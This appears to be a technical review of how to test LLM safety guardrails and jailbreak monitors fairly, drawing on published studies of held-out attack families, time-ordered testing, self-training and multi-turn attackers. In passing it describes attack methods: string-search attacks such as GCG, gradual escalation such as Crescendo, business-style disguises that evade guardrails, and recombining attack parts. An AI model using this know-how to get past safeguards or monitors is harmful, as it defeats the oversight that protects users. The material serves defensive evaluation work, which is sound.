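A feature can have a low score and still be useful. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool outputs, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift between two features that carry the same information without changing the probe's predictions. When Fomin removed the 14 supposed shortcuts, AUC fell by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the gap. The score is more useful for choosing which features to inspect than for predicting how a defence will perform.

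### Public prompts and new ones

Testers can't hold out a dataset when the developers have already trained the defence and won't disclose the training data. They can write new prompts instead, as Richard Young did in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy dropped the most on those prompts, by 57 points. The eight other guardrails with published figures lost between 6.5 and 45.6 points.

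Some of these losses come from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that never flagged anything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young's published totals are detailed enough to estimate accuracy on the harmful prompts alone:

| Guardrail | All prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts only, public → new |
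|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | about 90% → 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | about 50% → 46–53% |

The figures are ranges because the totals don't show how each guardrail handled the 10 new harmless prompts. LlamaGuard's 26-point drop almost disappears, and it missed most harmful prompts of both kinds. Qwen3Guard's drop is real and about as large as Young reported.

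Young considered Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the best at generalising because it had the smallest gap. But it caught only half of the harmful prompts and misclassified a third of the harmless ones. A guardrail that guessed at random would have no gap, so a small gap is a good sign only if accuracy is high on both sets.

Qwen3Guard's drop could still come from memorisation or from harder prompts. The public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so they had plenty of time to enter training data. But the new prompts may also be harder, because Young disguised them. Those framed as corporate business had a 97% error rate across all the guardrails. Some of the new prompts may also be ambiguous. In one printed example, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a vendor database, which could be an honest question.

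Greater difficulty very likely explains much of the drop, but Young's data don't show how much. A tester could separate the explanations by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones and rewriting public requests in professional language. Memorisation would be an unlikely cause if Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the new blunt prompts, but the better explanation if it missed many of them while catching the public ones.

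### Two near-perfect results

Two recent defences performed almost perfectly on attack families missing from their training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which is designed to stop users from extracting a hidden system prompt. It checks each message on its own, then links similar messages within a session into a graph. A neural network classifies suspicious graphs by their shape and the strength of their links.

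Nayan and colleagues held out each of four attack families in turn, excluding it from both training and validation, which is good practice. AdvGuard caught 99.9% of one family and 100% of the other three, with no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal and produce many related queries, so they may be almost the same attack to a detector that looks for clusters of similar messages.

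The harmless data may have made the task even easier. Nayan and colleagues took most of it from collections of separate items, such as maths problems, film reviews and factual questions. A session of unrelated questions forms few links, while repeated attempts to extract a prompt form many. When they mixed attacks with real multi-turn conversations, the false alarm rate rose to between 1.3% and 3.4%. A simple filter that added up the similarity within each cluster, without the neural network, also caught all the attacks in those mixtures, which suggests the attacks were easy to recognise.

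AdvGuard did less well on attacks with other goals. It caught 93.7% of jailbreaks, with a false alarm rate of 10.1%. Jailbreaks are a harder test of generalisation than a different prompt-extraction method, though AdvGuard was not designed to detect them.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a defence to strengthen or weaken some of the target model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The training attacks were plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, a method that searches automatically for a string of characters that makes the model comply. With only 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples, the defence raised the average share of attacks that five models rejected from 71% to 96.6%. The tests covered nine types of attack, six of them absent from training.

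Five of those six types also search for strings of characters, and one is a variant of GCG, so they look like weak tests of generalisation. Some were also weak attacks, since the undefended Llama model rejected 95% of one type and 97% of another.

Unseen attacks were not necessarily harder to reject here. On two of the models, AttentionSwitch rejected 91–98% of the unseen search-based attacks but only 73–74% of human-written jailbreaks, which it had trained on.

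Another experiment by Obidov and colleagues partly answers the objection. They trained the defence only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and it still rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, so its success didn't depend on training on GCG. It may have learned to recognise harmful requests whatever text surrounds them. But attacks that add a string usually leave the request readable, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks that hide it. The lowest rejection rate in this experiment was 85%, both for DeepSeek against requests rewritten by an attacker model and for OpenChat against human-written jailbreaks.

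The harmless data could have helped this defence too, because it came from a collection of ordinary instructions while the harmful requests came from safety benchmarks. Obidov and colleagues checked for this with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words. The models wrongly refused 10.1% of them with the defence and 8.6% without it. The increase is small, so the defence probably wasn't just reacting to vocabulary.

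Both defences need to be compared with simple detectors, such as one that counts similar messages or one that spots strings of gibberish. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2024) compared 18 defences and found that simple baselines could compete with many advanced defences on unfamiliar attacks.

### How held-out attacks leak into training

Even a few prompts misfiled into the training set could spoil a test by making a supposedly unseen attack family look easy. When Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training set, performance on a test subset of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

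Near-duplicates are the most obvious leak, and they can occur even between datasets with different names. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), the training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection. Testers should search for matching openings and closely similar meanings as well as exact copies. Fomin found that 10.5% of samples were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. Holding out one dataset doesn't remove copies of its samples from the others, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger than Fomin measured.

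A defence can also recognise a harmful goal it has seen in another attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a released jailbreak family whose prompts all contained the same underlying request, so a detector could score perfectly by learning that request. The researchers rebuilt the family with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the attack. Testers can prevent this leak by assigning each goal to training or testing before generating any attacks, and keeping that division in every fold.

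Shared generators are harder to notice. One model sometimes writes several attack types and leaves the same patterns in all of them. The same *Beyond AUROC* collection also contains the opposite case, three versions of a persuasion attack written by different models. If a tester counted these as three families and held one out, the persuasion mechanism would remain in training. By contrast, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, who exploit the flow of a conversation in ways that single-turn automated attacks do not.

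Testers can't remove the data that a pretrained component has already been trained on, and that data may include the attacks they hold out. ProtectAI v2, a published detector, caught all 300 encoded attacks held out from Akhi's classifier, probably because its developers had trained it on similar ones. The same detector caught 79% of Akhi's planted instructions but only 8% of Fomin's, so a good result on one held-out set may not carry over even to another set of the same kind. Fomin's probes have a related problem, because they read the activations of chat models that may have been trained on the held-out attacks during safety training. Testers can check for overlap if developers disclose their training data. If developers don't, testers should describe the attack family as held out from the final training stage only.

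Repeatedly checking the held-out results also leaks information. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a defence on the same 100 held-out campaigns, and each version has a true ASR of 10%. If their errors are independent, the best version will usually show an ASR of only 4% or 5% by luck. Fomin ran a small risk of this by using held-out accuracy to choose the layer for some models. Obidov and colleagues avoided it by tuning their settings only on the three attack types used in training.

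A stricter solution is to hold out families at two levels. The developer sets aside one family for testing, then chooses settings by holding out each of the remaining $K-1$ families in turn. The developer then retrains on all $K-1$ with the chosen settings and uses the test family once, after every decision is final. Each family takes a turn as the test family. With six families, this requires 30 training runs for each setting tried (five for each test family), plus six final runs with the chosen settings.

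### Extending the design to conversations

For a monitor that follows whole conversations, the main things to hold out are the attacker's strategy, the generator and the length, but existing collections often tie these together. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses 14,038 conversations from 24 sources, with 2 to 102 turns and a median of eight. To fill gaps in existing collections, it adds synthetic attacks that escalate gradually over 9 to 32 turns. Holding out those attacks would remove a strategy, a source and many long conversations at once, so if the ASR then rose, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

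It is better to generate attacks so that every strategy appears with every attacker model and in every length range. The test generator in *Conf-Guard* does part of this, using an attacker model with 13 strategies across 10 topics. With three attacker models and three length ranges, 13 strategies would give $13 \times 3 \times 3 = 117$ combinations. The tester can then hold out one strategy while keeping all the attacker models and length ranges, and can hold out an attacker model or a length range in the same way.

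Harmless conversations have to follow the same plan. If models write the attacks and people write the harmless conversations, the monitor can learn to detect machine-written text. Each generator should therefore write both, and the tester should remove both when holding that generator out. The tester should also match long attacks with long harmless conversations, including some that change topic or gradually become more detailed. When testing length, it is usually most useful to hold out the longest conversations, because an attacker can keep talking past the lengths used in training. Holding out a middle range is an easier test, since the monitor has trained on both shorter and longer conversations.

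The final test holds out all three together. Suppose the shop's monitor has an ASR of 4% on new conversations of familiar kinds, 9% with a new strategy, 7% with a new generator and 12% with longer conversations. If the increases added up, the ASR with all three changes would be $4 + 5 + 3 + 8 = 20\%$. An observed rate of 45% would mean that the monitor handles one unfamiliar feature by using the familiar ones, and often fails when all three change.

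Joint hold-outs use up a lot of data. To keep all three features of a test combination unseen, the tester must remove every training conversation that shares its strategy, generator or length. That leaves $12 \times 2 \times 2 = 48$ of the 117 combinations. The monitor might then do worse because it had less to learn from, so the tester should also train a version on an equally small sample drawn from all 117. Running every joint fold would take 117 training runs. A tester who can't run them all can choose a few at random before seeing any results, and report every result.

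## Testing defences on attacks in the order they appeared

A deployed defence can learn only from past attacks, and time-ordered testing reproduces this limit. The tester trains the defence on attacks up to some date, tests it on attacks from the next period, adds those attacks to the training data and repeats. When a tester instead holds out one attack family, the defence may still train on attacks invented long after that family.

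### A four-month example

Suppose the kitchenware shop has four months of dated conversations, and customers find a new trick each month. In January they complain of dented boxes, in February they quote a rival's price, in March they pose as managers, and in April they plant instructions in product reviews. The tests would run as follows:

| Round | Train on | Test on | New trick in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
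| 1 | January | February | Rival's price |
| 2 | January–February | March | Posing as a manager |
| 3 | January–March | April | Planted instructions |

A random split that puts 80% of all the conversations in the training set would also put about 80% of April's planted instructions there. The monitor would then do well on the rest, but a monitor built in March could not have been trained on any of April's planted instructions.

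The tester should also keep a copy of the January monitor and run it, unchanged, on every later month. If its performance drops, the later attacks probably differ from the ones it was trained on. The difference in performance between it and the retrained monitor shows how much retraining helps.

### Three rules from malware detection

Researchers who build malware detectors ran into this problem years earlier. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malicious apps caught with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. With randomly shuffled data, two of the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58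 and 0.32.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones.
3. The test must contain malicious examples in roughly the proportion found in real use.

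The third rule has a large effect on F1. One detector scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. ASR and the false alarm rate don't depend on the mix of attacks and benign inputs in this way, but the number of false alarms per attack caught does.

To compare detectors over $N$ periods, the researchers averaged the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ from the separate periods, giving half weight to the first and the last:

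$$\text{average score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}.$$

A detector that collapses for one month can still have a good average, so testers should report the separate periods too.

The date of a label also matters, because antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle. A tester who retrains a 2015 detector on verdicts that settled in 2016 gives it information that nobody had in 2015.

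### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* applies this approach to jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from WildChat, a public collection of dated chatbot conversations, and meet the second rule because they cover the same months as the attacks.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks simulate what people might have used each day. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site, kept 76 single-message exploits that work with any harmful request, and estimated each exploit's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on each day. They treated an exploit as first appearing on the day its net votes peaked.

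They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to imitate a novice, who favours popular jailbreaks, or an experienced user, who favours those gaining votes fastest. If $v_i$ is the net vote count of jailbreak $i$, its weight is $w_i = \max(v_i, 0)$ for a novice and $w_i = \max(dv_i/dt, 0)$ for an experienced user, and the chance of drawing it is $w_i / \sum_j w_j$. The researchers took the other 900 or so jailbreaks from internet forums and relabelled them by hand. Nearly all the jailbreaks lacked a harmful request, so the researchers added a different one to each of those to stop a detector from memorising the requests.

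They then trained a small language model on the first month as a detector. With false alarms held at 0.1%, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. Two other versions were retrained every week on all the data so far, one with correct labels and one with labels that the previous week's detector had assigned. The second method is called self-training, and after the first month it needs no human labels at all. Over the whole test period, the detectors missed these shares of attacks:

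| Detector | Missed at 0.1% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The size of the decline is uncertain because the 5.5% comes from a single run, and the fixed detector's results varied by about two percentage points either way when the researchers repeated the training. The advantage of retraining is clearer, at least at the lower false alarm rate.

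The 0.3% is weak evidence of how the detector handles new exploits, though. The simulation drew 3,000 attacks from only 74 exploits (two of the 76 never came up), or about 40 attacks per exploit. Most attacks in a given week therefore reused an exploit that the retrained detector could already have seen.

### A separate monitor for novel attacks

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effect instead of their wording. When the target gives a harmful reply, the monitor separates the user's harmful request from the text around it. It then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and sends the resulting prompts to a model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a reusable jailbreak.

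With false alarms at 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 18.5% of all attempts, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector at the same false alarm rate. But the monitor did better on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the dataset. Counting only attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught 79% of GCG attacks and 51% of AutoDAN attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. The monitor was presumably still at its 1% setting, but the researchers give no false alarm rate for the detector in this comparison, so the gap is only approximate.

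The monitor acts after the target has replied, so it can't prevent the first harmful answer. It could still give analysts examples for updating the detector.

### What the dated data leave out

The attacks are from 2023, and votes on a website only roughly indicate which exploits people used. Because the simulation draws ten attacks a day, it captures changes in which exploits people prefer but not a surge in the number of attacks. It also starts each exploit at its peak, which leaves out the early days when few people knew about it.

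The first rule may not fully hold either. The detector was built on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, so the underlying model may already have been trained on text about these jailbreaks before the researchers trained it on the first month. If so, the measured decline could be smaller than the true decline.

Each attack uses a single message, and none of the attackers responds to the detector. Retraining may not help against attackers who do respond. In malware detection, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that none of the earlier methods it tested improved both performance over time and resistance to deliberate evasion.

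Newer evidence with dates comes from the security company Sangfor. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed its guardrail in live use from April to June 2026 and released test sets for six threats in the order they entered the guardrail's updates. The threats came from production traffic, but again almost all of that traffic was single-turn.

For multi-turn attacks, testers may have to assemble their own data. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combines several public collections of conversations, including WildChat and two from hacking events at the DEF CON conference. Most of the conversations are harmless, even in the collections from people who enjoy breaking chatbots, so finding the attacks would take a lot of labelling. Testers could instead date each multi-turn strategy by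 its first publication and generate attacks in that order. This timeline would only be approximate, because attackers may start using a strategy well before it is published.

### Why self-training can fail

Self-training works only if the old detector labels most of the new data correctly. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out when this holds for linear classifiers. Let $\rho$ be the furthest that any example has to move between one period and the next, and let $1/R$ be the margin, the distance the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the examples. If $\rho < 1/R$ and the proportions of the two classes stay the same, then with high probability

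$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}} + L^{*} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the old classifier's loss on the old data, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the retrained classifier's loss on the new data, and $L^{*}$ is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new data. When a shift is larger than the margin, the old classifier may put the new examples on the wrong side of its boundary, and retraining then reinforces the mistake.

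Even when shifts are small, the bound at least doubles with every round, because the factor in front of $L_{\text{old}}$ is at least 2. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss does grow exponentially. *JailbreaksOverTime* involved about 40 weekly rounds without coming close to this worst case.

The researchers also tested the idea on school portraits, using a classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 to label the sitters by gender. It was 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, while working through the years in between raised it to 84%. Self-training did not help when the researchers gradually mixed in more of the late photographs, which increased their share but left them just as different from the early ones.

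This matters for jailbreaks because a new trick can spread slowly and still look nothing like the old ones. If a self-trained detector mislabels every instance of the trick, the slow spread doesn't help. The exploits on JailbreakChat probably resembled one another enough for the detector's labels to stay accurate, whereas GCG's strings of characters did not.

Self-training was fragile even on the JailbreakChat data. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of correct labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector they never updated. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about raised the share of attacks missed from 0.2% to 2.2% at the same false alarm rate.

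Malware researchers use the term self-poisoning for when a detector's wrong labels enter its training data and produce more wrong labels. *MORPH* (2024) reports that one earlier malware detector's F1 was 2.65% lower with updates on its own labels than without them.

### First contact and recovery

A defence can do badly when an attack first appears and still recover quickly. Robustness at first contact is how well the defence does before anyone updates it for the attack. Speed of recovery is how soon an update brings the attack success rate (ASR) back down, and with what drawbacks.

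Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defence can recover after an attack succeeds. They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and retrained an input filter on the results. They then adjusted the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged. Averaged over three target models, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on unseen variants. One of the six strategies was Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that gradually moves a conversation towards a forbidden subject, and its variant also disguised the user's messages.

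Without the imitations, the ASR after the update was about 12%, compared with 1.3% with all of them. The benchmark assumes that somebody notices the first successful attack, and noticing it may be the slowest step. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful output can do great damage.

Later systems try to detect new attacks automatically. AdaptiveGuard flags prompts that look unlike its training data and updates itself on them. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) fed it attacks one at a time and recorded its prediction before each update. It reached its best performance on a new attack type after a median of two updates, but they used only attacks that it had already flagged correctly. When Ming and colleagues tried it on their six threats, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation. They were testing a rival to their own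 system, but the failure is plausible because the misinformation looked like ordinary text and AdaptiveGuard updates only on prompts that look unusual.

GuardrailAgent has a similar limitation, because it doesn't learn from attacks that get past both its prompt check and its reply check. When the reply check catches an attack that the prompt check missed, GuardrailAgent stores the prompt for future use. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) started the system with no stored examples, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

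Another approach looks for new attack methods across a whole stream of prompts. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare the target's internal activations on recent attack prompts with those from each known method. For each prompt $X_r$ and known method $k$, a value $p_k(X_r)$ gives roughly the share of known examples that are at least as unusual as the prompt. The evidence that the last ten prompts come from something new is

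$$C_t = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(X_r).$$

The minimum is high only if every known method explains the prompts poorly. The alarm sounds when $C_t$ stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, so after an attacker switches method, it takes 12 prompts to clear the old method from the calculation. Qian and colleagues set the threshold using only known methods, as a fair test requires. The alarm detected 45.8% of unseen methods, and a version that takes the whole stream so far into account detected 64.8%. Both need a stream of attack prompts, but a real service would first have to separate the attacks from its ordinary traffic.

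Sangfor's updates show how different first contact and recovery can be. For each new threat, its system generates training examples, retrains the guardrail and tests it before release. The scores below are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Threat, in order of arrival | Original guardrail | Latest version before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
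| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

On average, the updates for earlier threats raised the guardrail's score on the next threat only from 58 to 64, while the update for that threat raised it to 98. The comparison somewhat understates how well the guardrail handles new threats, because the researchers chose threats that had got past it.

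F1 can also hide whether a guardrail is missing attacks or blocking harmless prompts. The original guardrail caught 97% of the role-play attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless role-play.

### Scoring a defence that updates itself

The tester has to fix a self-updating defence's whole update procedure before the test starts: what triggers an update, which data it uses, who supplies the labels, how the threshold is set and when a new version goes live. If a developer changes any of these after seeing April's attacks and then tests the defence on attacks from April or earlier, the results depend on information that wasn't available when those attacks appeared.

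Comparing detectors at exactly 0.1% false alarms is fair, but a live service must choose its threshold before the traffic arrives. *Beyond AUROC* points out that a threshold chosen on one body of harmless text may produce a different false alarm rate on another. The tester should therefore set the threshold on past conversations and report the false alarm rate in the next period.

Labelling apps to retrain a detector costs money. In *TESSERACT*, labelling the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions each month, 709 in all, raised one detector's average F1 over two years from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82. Setting aside apps with uncertain predictions gave 0.72 with no labels for retraining, but left 10,283 apps for someone to check. Evaluations of a defence that holds back suspicious conversations should likewise include the cost of checking them.

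The delay in updating a defence should be measured from the first successful attack. Sangfor's updates took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand, and closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months. But those times start when staff begin to confirm a threat, and the system needs at least 30 examples of it. They exclude the period before that, when attacks may already be succeeding.

A simple measure of the damage is the expected number of successful campaigns over $D$ days,

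$$H = \sum_{d=1}^{D} n_d\,a_d,$$

where $n_d$ is the number of campaigns on day $d$ and $a_d$ is the ASR that day. Suppose a new trick brings the kitchenware shop 50 campaigns a day. Defence A lets through 40% of them for two days, then updates and lets through 2%. Defence B never updates and lets through 10%. After a week, A has given away 45 discounts and B 35. After two weeks, the totals are 52 and 70, so A is now ahead.

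If word spreads quickly and 600 of the 700 campaigns arrive in the first two days, A gives away 242 discounts and B still gives away only 70. The tester should therefore try several arrival patterns, and count severe harms separately from discounts.

Updates can also damage what already worked, so after every update the tester should rerun ordinary harmless conversations and older attacks, since those attacks may return. Sangfor does part of this by holding back any version whose F1 score on an earlier threat falls by more than five points.

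## Generating multi-turn attacks for a fair test

Holding out attack families and testing in date order determine which attacks a defence may learn from, but the tester still has to produce the attacks. Multi-turn attacks are harder to produce than single-message ones because each message after the first usually depends on the target's previous reply.

### Four sources of attacks

Testers can replay recorded conversations, write all the attacker's messages beforehand, let a model play the attacker live, or recruit people.

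| Source | Reacts to the target | Repeatable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed transcripts | No | Yes | Later messages answer replies that the new target may never give |
| Scripted plans | No, or only by fixed rules | Yes | The script can't work around a refusal |
| Live attacker models | Yes | Roughly | The attacker may refuse, repeat itself or lose its goal |
| People | Yes | No | Slow and expensive |

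The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls an evaluation static if the later inputs are fixed and interactive if they depend on the target's replies. Some static tests look interactive. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests models that protect people from social engineering. The defending model receives a suspicious contact's messages one at a time and sees its own earlier answers, but the contact's messages don't depend on those answers.

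Fixed messages make it easy to compare targets, since every target faces the same input. Live attackers give testers less control over that input. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AMT-X* that two runs of the same improvised attack can diverge completely.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with language models to simulate users who have ordinary requests. One model classifies the target's last reply, fixed rules choose what the user does next, and another model writes the message. The simulated user therefore makes the same move when two targets make the same mistake in different words. In the paper's trials, a model that improvised freely could wander from the scenario or reveal facts too early, while a template could not adapt. An attacker built like TurnFlow would be easier to audit than one that improvises freely, but it could only make moves that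 its designers had thought of.

Human attackers remain the hardest to replace. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which human attackers using several turns had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% against defences that had single-digit ASRs under automated single-turn attacks. The comparison changes both the attacker and the number of turns, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using human attackers. Crowdsourcing can produce short attacks in bulk, and *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) draws on 194,331 of them. Once collected, however, human attacks are a fixed set like any other.

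### Why replay breaks down

A tester can replay a conversation in two ways. In a full replay, the tester gives the defended target the recorded history, including the old target's replies, and asks for the next reply. In a message replay, the tester sends only the attacker's recorded messages and lets the defended target answer each one.

Both kinds of replay can mislead. Suppose the kitchenware shop recorded the ten-message haggle against its undefended bot, which said at message four that staff sometimes reduce the price of damaged stock. The new bot declines to discuss reductions. A full replay from message nine gives the new bot a history containing a concession it would never have made, so the defence may look too weak. In a message replay, the customer refers at message six to "the reduction you mentioned", the new bot correctly answers that it mentioned none, and the attack fails.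 The defence then looks too strong, because a real customer would have tried something else.

Replaying recorded attacks is still sound in one case, when the defence is a monitor that only reads the conversation. Such a monitor changes nothing until it raises an alarm, so recordings made with the same target show whether and when the first alarm would come, but not what the attacker would do after it.

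A replayed attack can also fail because the attacker developed it against a different target. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against each of three models. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% of trials against the other two. Each message went to a fresh session, so mismatched history can't explain the drop. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks found against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Adding a defence also changes the target, so a low ASR on attacks recorded without the defence is weak evidence that it works.

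Even a conversation with many turns may not test a monitor's memory. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half of an attack's messages were enough to recover its result. A tester measuring memory should therefore include a detector that reads only recent messages and check that it does worse.

### Five parts of an attack

When one live attacker beats another, the reason may be better messages, more retries or a more lenient judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues separate these explanations by dividing every attack into five parts:

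1. The judge scores the target's replies against the goal.
2. The strategy is the overall plan for the conversation, such as a pretence or an order of topics.
3. Message generation turns the plan into actual messages, either all beforehand or one at a time.
4. Refinement rewrites a message that failed.
5. Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

Because the parts are interchangeable, a tester can swap one and keep the other four, the target, the goals and the budget the same. If the shop runs two attackers that differ only in whether they write all their messages beforehand or write each one after seeing the last reply, any difference in ASR beyond chance comes from that choice.

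The judge needs extra care because it decides the final result, and the attacker often also uses its scores to decide when to retry. Changing the judge during a run could therefore change the attack as well as the scoring. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having several judges score the same finished conversations.

They compared five published methods on 159 harmful goals. Under the original settings, each method kept its own rules and could use up to 50 exchanges with the target. Under the smaller budget, every method had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The researchers also counted successes in two ways, by each method's own judge and by requiring three judges to agree. These are the ASRs against GPT-4o:

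| Method | Original budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Smaller budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

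ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes under the smaller budget, which fits its design, since it normally switches to a new approach when one fails. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when the same conversations were rescored with three judges required to agree. That rule is strict, since one overcautious judge can veto a real success, but the size of the drop shows that the original figure depended heavily on its judge. Crescendo succeeded on about eight more goals under the smaller budget, a difference that chance could easily produce.

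Chain of Attack ranked first under the original settings and third under the strictest ones, while Crescendo moved from fourth to first. A developer who tested a defence only against the method with the highest published ASR could have missed the one that ranked first under the strictest settings.

Zhang and colleagues then started from Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other methods. Message generation made the most difference, while refinement and flow control made moderate differences. They kept the best version at each stage before changing the next part, so the results for the later parts might differ with another generator.

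### Recombined attacks as unseen tests

The researchers also combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attacker. It had the highest ASR on 19 of 21 targets, beating both original attackers, although this result depends on one judge.

A tester can recombine parts of known attack methods to produce attacks that no developer has trained on. If five published methods each have one generator, one refinement rule and one flow controller, these parts give $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ combinations, only five of which are the original methods. Some combinations won't work, and others will barely differ because several methods use similar rules. The tester can still give developers conversations from the five originals, withhold some of the other combinations, and generate the test conversations only after the defence is final.

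These attacks belong on the third step of the novelty ladder, as new combinations of known parts. How new they look to a monitor also depends on which part changed. A new generator changes the messages, which every monitor reads. A new flow controller may change only the points at which the attacker retries or restarts, so the attack may look much the same to a monitor that reads one conversation at a time.

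A recombined attack can also succeed more often just because it is stronger. Suppose the shop's known methods succeed in 60% of campaigns without the defence and 6% with it, so the defence cuts their success rate to a tenth. A recombined attack succeeds in 80% without the defence. If it succeeds in 8% with the defence, its success rate has also fallen to a tenth, so the defence is no less effective against the new combination. If it succeeds in 24%, its success rate has fallen only to three tenths, and the defence probably depends on something in the familiar combinations.

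### What the attacker learns between rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries*, which Jain and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, measures how much an attacker gains from feedback. Its 21 test scenarios include rating a supplier, drafting replies to support tickets and summarising the reviews of a research paper. In each battle, the attacker model controls one piece of the input, such as the supplier's questionnaire answer, and gets up to 15 rounds to produce a forbidden result. An automatic check determines whether each round's attack succeeded. Three models each played both attacker and target, and each pairing fought five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

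The researchers scored the same battles as if they had stopped earlier:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

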